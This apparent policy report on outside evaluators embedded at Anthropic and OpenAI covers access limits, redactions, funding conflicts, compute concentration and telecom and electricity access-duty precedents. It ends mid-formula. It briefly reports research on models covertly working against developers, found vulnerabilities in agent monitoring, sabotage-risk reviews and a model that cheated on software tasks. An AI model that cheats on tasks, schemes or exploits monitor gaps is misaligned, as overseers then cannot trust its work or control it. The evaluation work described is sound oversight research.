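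In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise soon afterwards. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. It also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six METR team members have company equipment and workspace, and that their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

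OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), quotes many of the terms.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic judges what falls within the redaction categories |
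| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI or other evidence confirms it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
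| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The non-profit laboratory Transluce has described its terms in most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. OpenAI approves each person in advance and decides whether to grant Transluce's requests to see more. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

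The restriction on internal models is the most serious in the list, because a company may use a model for a long time before releasing it. Transluce will be able to study how such a model behaves, but its public report can cover only released models. The OpenAI Foundation's board committee on safety, which is separate from management, will get the full report, but regulators and outside researchers would still have to trust the committee.

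Companies readily provide compute under these agreements. OpenAI pays for Transluce's and promises Apollo Research the tools and compute its tests require, and Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the assessment described below. But none of these published descriptions includes a maximum, so OpenAI could be paying for a thousand dollars' worth of compute or a million. METR's estimate for a two-month investigation is over $10 million in credits, which is why the contract should specify the amount. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists too few resources as one of three reasons embedded evaluations could achieve little, alongside too little access and findings that don't influence decisions.

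OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before the public hears about them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists this among the seven principles the company published in September. The request is reasonable, because a report on an unrepaired flaw would help anyone trying to exploit it. In return, evaluators should ask for a deadline and the right to test the repair. After METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent monitoring, the company said it had patched those that affected its production systems. METR had not verified this when it published, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), which links to a summary of that work.

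### Talking to employees

MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought talking to staff mattered because employees "tell you what you're missing". An evaluator who only searches logs may not discover that some other system keeps none.

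Apollo Research may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told MPR News that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A second rule limits how Apollo Research can use what it hears. Say an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds independent proof, such as a gap in the monitor's records. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the claim is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the claim itself. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest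 mistakes. It also makes the least documented problems the hardest to publish, even though evaluators most need to talk to people about those problems.

The approval rule looks worse after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals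 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is confidential. Either way, an employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute that, by Korbak's account, involved contact with an evaluator will probably be careful around evaluators. OpenAI's approved list may help the employees on it, since it makes clear that the company allows them to have these conversations. But an employee who isn't on the list can't raise a concern with Apollo Research in private. A better clause would let any employee speak to the evaluators confidentially about safety, list the few subjects that are off limits, and bar the company from punishing anyone who followed the clause in good faith.

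### What METR could publish about Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the most revealing test so far of a redaction clause, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic gave it access to: measurements from several stages of training, the compute used in each stage, unreleased models' scores, and forecasts for a future model.

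METR could publish its main conclusion, an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It could also publish an analysis of benchmark scores, in which the growth rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate.

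Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if the report contained a method for training models faster, publishing it could cause the acceleration METR was worried about. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive Anthropic had.

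The redactions matter because the benchmark estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on choices made in the analysis. A year of work would yield about 13 months of progress at the old rate if the figure were 1.1, and almost three years if it were 2.9. METR's judgement that the true figure is around 2 rests partly on evidence that nobody outside can examine. Readers would also need the missing details on bottlenecks to guess whether the acceleration will last.

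Two terms of the agreement limited the damage. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Without the second term, readers would have assumed that they had seen the evidence. METR disclosed less about redactions in its spring report on four companies, mentioning them only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Before that, some companies had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

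The redaction right didn't stop METR from disagreeing in public, either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion. METR was able to report this, which it might not have been able to do if its agreement had allowed the check to be ended without disclosure. Still, the check couldn't help outsiders judge whether a company keeps its promises about safety spending. Anthropic lists compute among the subjects it considers commercially sensitive. It gave METR free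 tokens to work with but did not let METR finish investigating how it divided its own compute.

Under the terms that Anthropic announced in October, it can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only within categories set in advance. But Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within a category. If one of the categories is "information useful to competitors", it could cover almost anything about how the company trains models. The categories would limit redactions more if an independent person ruled on disputed passages within a few days.

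### How independent the evaluators are

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September, before most of these agreements existed. They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and get the same access as highly privileged employees. They also ask for several organisations with different expertise, protection from retaliation, and openness about methods, findings and terms. They say redactions should protect only specific interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and that the redaction process should have a time limit.

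OpenAI's agreements do well on the second point, because they cover four organisations that look at different questions, and reasonably well on openness about terms. They fail the test of equal access, as Transluce itself says. METR's access at Anthropic comes closer to an employee's, but the permission to redact any non-public information in the November assessment was much wider than the Forum's list. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes Accenture as a firm that helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. If Accenture also earns significant fees from selling or installing Anthropic's products, the arrangement breaks the Forum's rule on other business.

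Goodfire is hard to classify. Mowshowitz thinks its work resembles contract research for OpenAI, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. According to that report, Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favour. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't expect a verdict on OpenAI from it.

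The harshest critic of the whole approach, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, for four reasons. The most serious, in Gyges's view, is that METR's staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, which METR discloses. METR also has only about 35 employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which have monetary value, and some of its funding can be traced to a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, though Gyges treats this as perhaps the least important reason. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that a bank examiner works for the government and can't be dismissed by the bank.

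The staffing argument is strong because putting six people at each of six companies would take 36 people, more than METR's entire staff. Donated compute helps a small team read more, but Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators at OpenAI had to hand much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The argument about tokens seems weaker than it first appears. METR could in principle raise money and pay list price, but nobody sells access to an unreleased model, so an evaluator who paid for every token would depend on Anthropic's permission just as much as one who got them free. Gyges also acknowledges speculating about part of the funding, since the money reached METR through a RAND programme and Gyges can't prove that anyone intended it to. There is some evidence that METR is open about conflicts arising from social ties. It disclosed that a member of the November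 team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. An accounting firm, though, would probably have taken that person off the job.

Gyges is mostly right about Anthropic's power to end the arrangement. METR admits that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. In the spring, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its findings, and tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. Yet METR also told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence, had dropped a planned check, and might have missed its own warning threshold. A body that existed only for show probably wouldn't have published these claims. METR can report what it sees as long as the company lets it stay, but unlike a regulator, it can't make anyone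 act on its reports.

Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons to keep a training method out of a public report, but not to keep it from a board committee or a government official who is bound to secrecy. Charnock and colleagues propose two changes that need no additional compute. They would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body, and to a government if that fails. They would also require a company that refuses a request for information to give the evaluator a specific reason.

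Government pressure has so far relied on promises from companies. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls those auditors may have to check are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

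It is also unclear how much an auditor must see. OpenAI says its four November agreements help meet its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If so, a company could satisfy the pledge with a six-week pilot whose results on internal models stay secret. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

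## Testing whether concentration causes the limits on scrutiny

Critics of large technology companies tend to attribute all the limits on outside testing to the concentration of compute. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) makes this case in terms of fundamental rights in the European Union. Only companies that can finance huge projects, or reserve scarce capacity years ahead, can secure the chips, electricity and engineering needed to build advanced models. Good models then attract customers, whose money pays for the next generation of hardware. Research groups without industrial-scale compute can still study small models and efficient methods, but they may be unable to "reproduce, scrutinise, or challenge" claims about frontier systems. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of the sciences, but researchers may lack the means to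 exercise it on the models that matter most.

The argument is most convincing about reproduction. If training GPT-5 cost around $1 billion, no university can repeat it to check what OpenAI says about it. But a university with $1 billion would still lack OpenAI's data and code. The case is less clear for scrutinising or challenging a claim, which takes far less compute. Marciniak's article is a narrative review with no new data. Its evidence on research comes from two studies of the compute divide, which looked at who publishes AI research and who does the compute-intensive part of it. Neither study looked at who can test a finished model.

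Marciniak lists four conditions that together make a company's private decisions most dangerous to people's rights: the service is important, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them reviewed. The article doesn't treat size as wrong in itself. More competition would mainly make the provider easier to replace, and a company with many rivals could still keep its decisions secret and refuse a review.

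Imagining one change at a time is one way to find out how much concentration matters. Some real cases come close to each change.

### Free compute, but no further permission

METR is already close to this situation. It accepts no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering.

Free compute would help a lot in evaluating released models, because evaluators could afford enough runs to catch rare failures. The gain would be largest for evaluators who now pay the most for each useful answer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) cites research showing that speakers of less common languages get less useful output for their money. Providers also charge in US dollars, so a fall in the local currency can push an evaluator's costs far over budget.

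But free tokens did not give METR full access. During the six days at OpenAI, the investigators had about $400,000 of credits but still could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the autumn assessment, then dropped the check on how it allocates its own compute.

The clearest account of limits on scrutiny that more compute would not have removed comes from a METR researcher who worked on the spring report on four companies. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the researcher explains that METR had to justify every question in advance by showing an obvious link to the risk of misaligned AI. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form humans can't read, but not for a detailed description of a company's training process, which might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications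 staff reviewed the companies' answers. Only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the information until the companies had finished their redactions, which took months. When the group could talk to other experts, those experts raised many new considerations.

Governments can also block access to a model for people who are willing to pay. Fortune (2026) reported that in early June 2026, US Commerce Department export controls forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its top models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) names them as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 later ended, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Ownership of the world's chips probably barely changed in the few weeks between the loss of access to Fable 5 and its return. Security policy caused the cutoff, and a competitive chip market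 would not have prevented it.

### The weights, but no compute

Suppose a developer publishes a frontier model's weights, but researchers get no chips. They could store the weights and compare them with another version, but they could not run the model.

Compute is the real obstacle here. Full fine-tuning of Amazon's open-weight Ergo takes about 220 A100 chips, which cost about $74,000 a week at $2 per chip-hour. Most of the academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget. Few outsiders could have repeated OpenAI's fine-tuning experiment on its gpt-oss models either.

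Still, this doesn't show that concentration is to blame. Cloud services are only moderately concentrated worldwide, and customers are competing for scarce chips. Nvidia is the company most likely to have market power. If half of the rental price pays for Nvidia's chips and 70% of that is margin, eliminating the margin would reduce the $74,000 to about $48,000. That reduction is an upper limit on the effect of market power, because the margin also pays for Nvidia's research and partly reflects the shortage. A university that can't afford $74,000 for a week's work often couldn't afford $48,000 either.

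Adan and colleagues studied evaluators who can design tests but don't control the infrastructure to run them. They examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, and the roles of all ten member institutes in three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. The African projects that controlled the design but not the infrastructure achieved partial independence at most. In the joint tests, the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute, the only African member, annotated data in an early exercise and by 2025 was writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of it running a model.

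That last result is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also acknowledge that the division of work doesn't show whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. Their more useful finding is that being credited as a co-author did not give an institute control over the test. A grant for compute would help Kenya's institute run its own tasks, but the institutes leading the exercise would still decide which models to test and how to score them.

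### A competitive compute market, with one owner per model

For the next test, suppose dozens of companies design good chips and hundreds rent them out, but OpenAI still owns GPT-6 and Anthropic still owns Claude.

Competition that eliminated Nvidia's margin would lower token prices somewhat. METR estimates that a two-month investigation would cost $10 million. As before, we assume that half the token price is the developer's mark-up and about 17% is Nvidia's margin. The bill would fall to about $8.3 million if the developer passed on exactly the saving from Nvidia's margin, or to about $6.5 million if it kept charging twice its costs. Either saving would be worthwhile, but METR would gain little because it usually gets its tokens free.

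Permission would probably change much less, because developers facing the same compute market already make very different decisions. METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Those 20 business days match the minimum in the EU code. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released less than two months after GPT-5, had one week. Market concentration was the same for both companies, and the supply of compute can't have changed enough in two months to explain the difference. The companies may have had different amounts of spare capacity, or Anthropic may have thought a smaller step in capability needed less testing.

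Competition would help evaluators mainly by giving them alternatives when a developer refuses access. Cheaper compute might let more developers reach the frontier, which would increase the number of comparable models available to study. This would help research on how frontier models behave in general, but not an evaluator who needs to know what one company's unreleased model can do.

A vertically integrated company could also use its control of chips to hinder an evaluator, for example by refusing to rent them to a group that had criticised its models. Such a case would be direct evidence for Marciniak's claim, but none seems to be on record. The documented refusals come from developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute.

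### Sorting the restrictions by cause

The table assigns each restriction to its main cause. "Secrecy" means protecting trade secrets or reputation, and "security" means preventing theft or misuse.

| Restriction | Main cause | Would more competition remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few comparable models to study after one developer refuses | Concentration among developers | Yes, if new developers reached the frontier |
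| Universities can't run or fine-tune the largest open-weight models | Price and scarcity | Partly |
| One investigation can cost millions of dollars in tokens | Price | Partly |
| Testers share an endpoint with a low rate limit | Scarcity, and the developer's choice of whom to serve | Only if it brought more chips |
| Testers get days before a release | Pressure to release | No, and it might shorten the time |
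| Outsiders can't use unreleased models | Secrecy and security | No |
| Companies redact evidence or leave questions about training unanswered | Secrecy | No, and it might increase redactions |
| Open-weight models come without their training data | Secrecy | Slightly, since some smaller developers publish theirs |
| Filters block research on weapons | Security | No |
| Companies suspend researchers' accounts | Security, through rules aimed at misuse | Not for the model in question |
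| A government cuts off foreign users | Security | No |
| Evaluators lack good tasks and skilled staff | A shortage of people | No, and rival employers might raise pay |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A developer can blame a low rate limit on scarce chips, but even METR's unusually high request would use only about 1% of OpenAI's compute while it lasted. The limit therefore also reflects how the developer prioritizes evaluators relative to paying customers.

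More competition in compute would create more rival AI developers, which would give each company more reason to redact external reports. Anthropic said it removed details from METR's report because they could help other AI developers. A company with no rivals would have less reason to hide its training methods, though it would still want to protect them from theft.

In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, describes hiring as the central constraint on its work, because it competes for staff with AI companies whose pay is rising fast. If cheaper compute brought in more AI companies, they would compete for the same people.

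Security restrictions may grow regardless of how concentrated the market is. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, expects access to models to get harder as developers tighten security. It has offered grants for methods that would let outsiders verify a test result without direct access to the model, but thinks these methods still need significant breakthroughs.

### Credits from the companies under review

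Even when companies give evaluators all the compute they need, accepting it may affect what the evaluators say. Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and cited free model access and donations from individual AI company employees as examples. Several companies provided free access for research even when METR was not evaluating their models. METR no longer accepts donations from staff at frontier companies.

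Adan and colleagues treat a foundation grant as money the evaluator controls, because the foundation can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They treat credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control. A provider that dislikes a report can stop renewing the credits without giving a reason.

The theft of METR's API key in March gives an idea of how much METR relies on donated tokens. The thieves used credits at a rate of about $10 million a year, and METR (2026) says it did not notice for three weeks partly because its own use is often large. If METR normally uses at least as much as the thieves did, paying list price would cost it $10 million a year or more, against the $71 million it recently raised. METR could probably afford that by cutting back on other work. It would then no longer rely on gifts, but it would still need each developer's permission to test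 unreleased models.

No one has measured how donated credits affect AI evaluations, so the best evidence comes from a different industry. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) calls for research into when and how independent evaluators can be swayed.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings properly, so some auditors were presumably making readings up. The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions and randomly put half of those in each region under new rules:

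- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
- A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

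Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the difference came from the arrangement rather than the auditors' character. Gujarat already had safeguards on paper. An auditor could serve the same factory for only three years in a row and could lose its licence for inaccurate reports. These safeguards did not prevent the false readings, which is a reason to doubt that conflict-of-interest policies alone will keep AI evaluators independent.

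The comparison has limits. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't isolate the effect of changing who paid the auditors. METR's staff don't earn fees from the companies they assess, whereas Gujarat's auditors competed for business. Pollution is also easier to check, since a second team can measure the same chimney within weeks. There may be no comparable way to check an AI evaluator's judgement that a risk is low. The closest similarity is that, in both cases, the company being assessed can choose its assessor and decline to have them back.

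Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared two credit-rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business to lose. If donated credits work the same way, a small allowance should influence an evaluator less than one its whole programme depends on.

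Industry support may also affect which questions researchers ask. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half the social media research in top journals had industry ties that the authors could have disclosed, and that most of these ties went undisclosed. Work with ties tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. The ties may not cause this difference, since people who study users' behaviour may also be more likely to seek out company partners. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes how industry support could shift research without any dishonesty. A company supports sincere researchers whose work already suits it, and they produce more than their unsupported colleagues. A developer could do the same with credits, for example by giving them to people who study misuse by customers but not to those who study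 the developer's own conduct.

A company can also bias a test through the terms on which it takes part. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites simulations in which testing 20 versions and keeping the best raises the expected top score by about 50 points. A company that tests many versions can therefore rank higher even if every vote is honest.

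The evidence about METR is mixed. It has admitted that its need for good relationships affected some of its judgement calls. But it also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more than other models, and in October 2025 it publicly said that parts of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk might be overconfident (METR, 2025). In that review, and again in November 2026, METR disagreed with some of Anthropic's reasoning but accepted that the risk was low. This could reflect either honest agreement or mild self-censorship. A better test would give the same evidence to a second team that receives nothing from the company and compare the two teams' conclusions.

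Brundage and colleagues would like auditors to move away from direct financial dependence on the companies they audit before the field grows much larger. Charnock and colleagues think agreements with clear access rights would reduce the risk that a developer restricts access partway through a review. Neither change would satisfy everyone. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some critics attack evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and those ties would remain even if evaluators paid for every token they used.

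### Fewer companies are easier to inspect

Concentration may also help oversight. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms because large data centres are easy to detect, officials can count chips and keep them from particular buyers, and a few companies dominate key steps in making chips. A government could therefore require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or keep a register of advanced chips.

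The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that international agreements would need the cooperation of fewer companies if control of compute is concentrated. It describes a system in which a developer notifies a government before training a very capable model, and the cloud company confirms the notification before supplying the chips. A developer could still avoid this check by renting chips in another country.

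Both documents mostly explain what governments could do, and neither tests whether concentration has improved oversight. They also deal mainly with detecting training runs, but an evaluator needs to know how the resulting model behaves, which a register of chips can't show. Sastry and colleagues themselves list further centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

Concentration does have a practical advantage for evaluators, though, because they have fewer companies to cover. METR covered four companies in its spring report. A $10 million investigation at each would cost $40 million in total, compared with $200 million for twenty companies. Placing six people at each of twenty companies would take 120 evaluators, more than three times METR's staff.

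Dealing with a few large companies also has drawbacks. Under a voluntary US framework, developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared the framework would entrench closed models with government approval. A source familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials had not clearly defined which models counted as state of the art. If a handful of companies help write the rules for their own inspections, those inspections may be easier to pass as well as to arrange.

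### Rivalry and testing time

More developers might also mean less time for testing. Axios linked the shrinking testing windows in July to the race between American companies to get new models to market. At the current pace, the length of software task that frontier models can handle grows by about a fifth in the four weeks a company might wait for evaluators. A company that is behind may be less willing to accept that delay than one in the lead.

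*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. These results support the idea that rivalry itself encourages risk-taking. However, the players did not have lawyers, regulators or a reputation to consider, as companies do. The experiment also does not establish whether ten developers would test less than five, since five may already be enough for a race.

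Rivalry can also increase access. In September, Anthropic promised outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI made a similar promise soon afterwards. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter cites posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and by Elon Musk, as calls for embedding outside evaluators. The companies may have been competing to look trustworthy, but they were also under political pressure after the Hugging Face incident. That pressure could have led even a company with no rivals to make the same promises.

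## How access duties have worked in telecoms and electricity

If more competition would not stop a developer from refusing access, a government can impose an access duty, a legal obligation to let outsiders use a facility on set terms. Regulators have decades of experience with these duties in telephone and electricity networks, where one company owned lines that its competitors needed.

| Regime | Facility | Who could claim access | How the price was set |
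|---|---|---|---|
| Common carriage (US telephones) | The carrier's services | Any paying customer, and other carriers the regulator had authorised | The carrier filed a public price list, which the regulator could reject |
| Unbundling (US Telecommunications Act of 1996) | Parts of the local network, such as the line to a house | Competing telephone companies | Forward-looking incremental cost |
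| Order 888 (US electricity, 1996) | High-voltage transmission lines | Wholesale buyers and sellers of power | A cost-based price list that also covered the owner's own wholesale sales |
| Openreach (Britain, 2005) | BT's local lines and exchanges | Competing telecoms companies | A regulated price based on cost |

### Common carriage

A common carrier has to serve anyone who asks and can pay, at reasonable prices and without unjust discrimination. Courts long ago imposed this duty on businesses such as ferries, and the Communications Act of 1934 applied it to American long-distance telephone companies. Each company proposed its own prices and conditions in a tariff, a public list it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The tariff took effect automatically unless the FCC rejected or suspended it.

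The duty did not stop AT&T from obstructing MCI, a start-up that sold private long-distance lines to businesses. MCI could build its own microwave towers between Chicago and St Louis, but it needed AT&T's local lines to reach customers' offices. MCI applied to the FCC in 1963, got permission in 1969 and began service in 1972. According to *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in the lawsuit that followed, AT&T negotiated for most of a year when MCI tried to expand. It then decided, without telling MCI, to file its terms with 49 state commissions, which would have forced MCI to fight them state by state. AT&T staff had written of "buying time" through "delaying tactics". In April 1974, the day after another court lifted an order protecting MCI, AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers at 24 hours' notice. A week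 later the FCC ordered AT&T to provide the connections.

AT&T also supplied poor connections. It insisted on joining the two networks at the customer's premises instead of at its own exchanges, although an internal study had warned that this meant "degraded service" and higher costs.

In 1980 a jury awarded MCI $600 million, which was tripled by law. The appeals court upheld part of the verdict and ordered a new trial on damages. The harm had come years earlier, in 1973, when MCI postponed 15 of its 34 planned routes and dismissed almost a third of its staff.

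### Unbundling in the United States

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to rent individual parts of their networks to competitors. A competitor could, for instance, rent the copper line to a house and connect it to its own switch. The FCC decided which parts the duty covered, considering whether competitors would struggle to offer a service without them. It also chose the pricing method, and state regulators calculated the prices.

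A competitor that rented a line still depended on the owner to process the order. In New York, competitors complained that Verizon was handling their orders badly. State and federal regulators investigated, and Verizon had to pay penalties and report on its performance. The FCC later narrowed the duty. It exempted most new broadband lines in 2003 and reduced the obligations on older telephone networks soon afterwards.

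### Order 888 and electricity

Many American utilities owned both power stations and the transmission lines that their competitors needed to reach buyers. Before 1996, if a utility refused a competitor access to its lines, the competitor could ask the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to order access in that one case. FERC explained in an order that this process worked badly because power deals often had to close quickly, and many opportunities would disappear before it could issue a final decision. Case-by-case orders would also be too slow for an evaluator with only one week before a model's release.

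In April 1996, FERC replaced case-by-case requests for access with a general rule. *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996), better known as Order 888, required every utility under FERC's authority to file a tariff open to all eligible users. Each utility had to put its own wholesale sales under the same tariff and separate the staff who ran its lines from those who sold its power. According to FindLaw, city-owned utilities and cooperatives that used another utility's lines under the tariff had to offer that utility comparable service on their own lines in return.

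FERC acknowledged in 1999 that separating the staff was not enough. Utilities still calculated how much capacity was left on their own lines, and competitors could not easily tell whether a line was really full. FERC then encouraged utilities to let independent regional organisations run their lines. It was still revising the tariff thirteen years after the original order, in *Preventing Undue Discrimination and Preference in Transmission Service* (2009).

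### Openreach and BT

BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, owned the lines from about 5,600 local exchanges to 28 million premises, and competitors repeatedly accused it of favouring its own retail business. In 2005 BT agreed with the regulator, Ofcom, to put the local network into a separate division called Openreach, which had to supply competitors on the same terms and through the same systems as BT's retail business.

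Competitors could use BT's network in two ways. With "bitstream" access, BT continued to run the connection and the competitor resold it under its own brand. With local loop unbundling, the competitor put its own equipment in BT's exchange and took control of the line, at an initial cost of around £100,000 per exchange.

Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015), in *Unbundling the Incumbent*, judge the separation a success and report that nobody had submitted a claim of discrimination since 2005. But in their data, bitstream connections were about 17% slower than BT's own in 2009. The difficulty of sharing a line may have caused this, but some people alleged that BT slowed its competitors down on purpose. In 2017 Ofcom fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it owed other companies for late installations. BT agreed the same year to make Openreach a legally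 separate company within the group.

### Two ways to set the price

An owner can also defeat an access duty by charging too much, so regulators need a pricing rule. The American unbundling rule used forward-looking incremental cost, which is what the network would cost if someone built it efficiently today. Leaving out a share of general overheads, which the FCC also allowed, the price per line is

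a = (r × K + M) ÷ N

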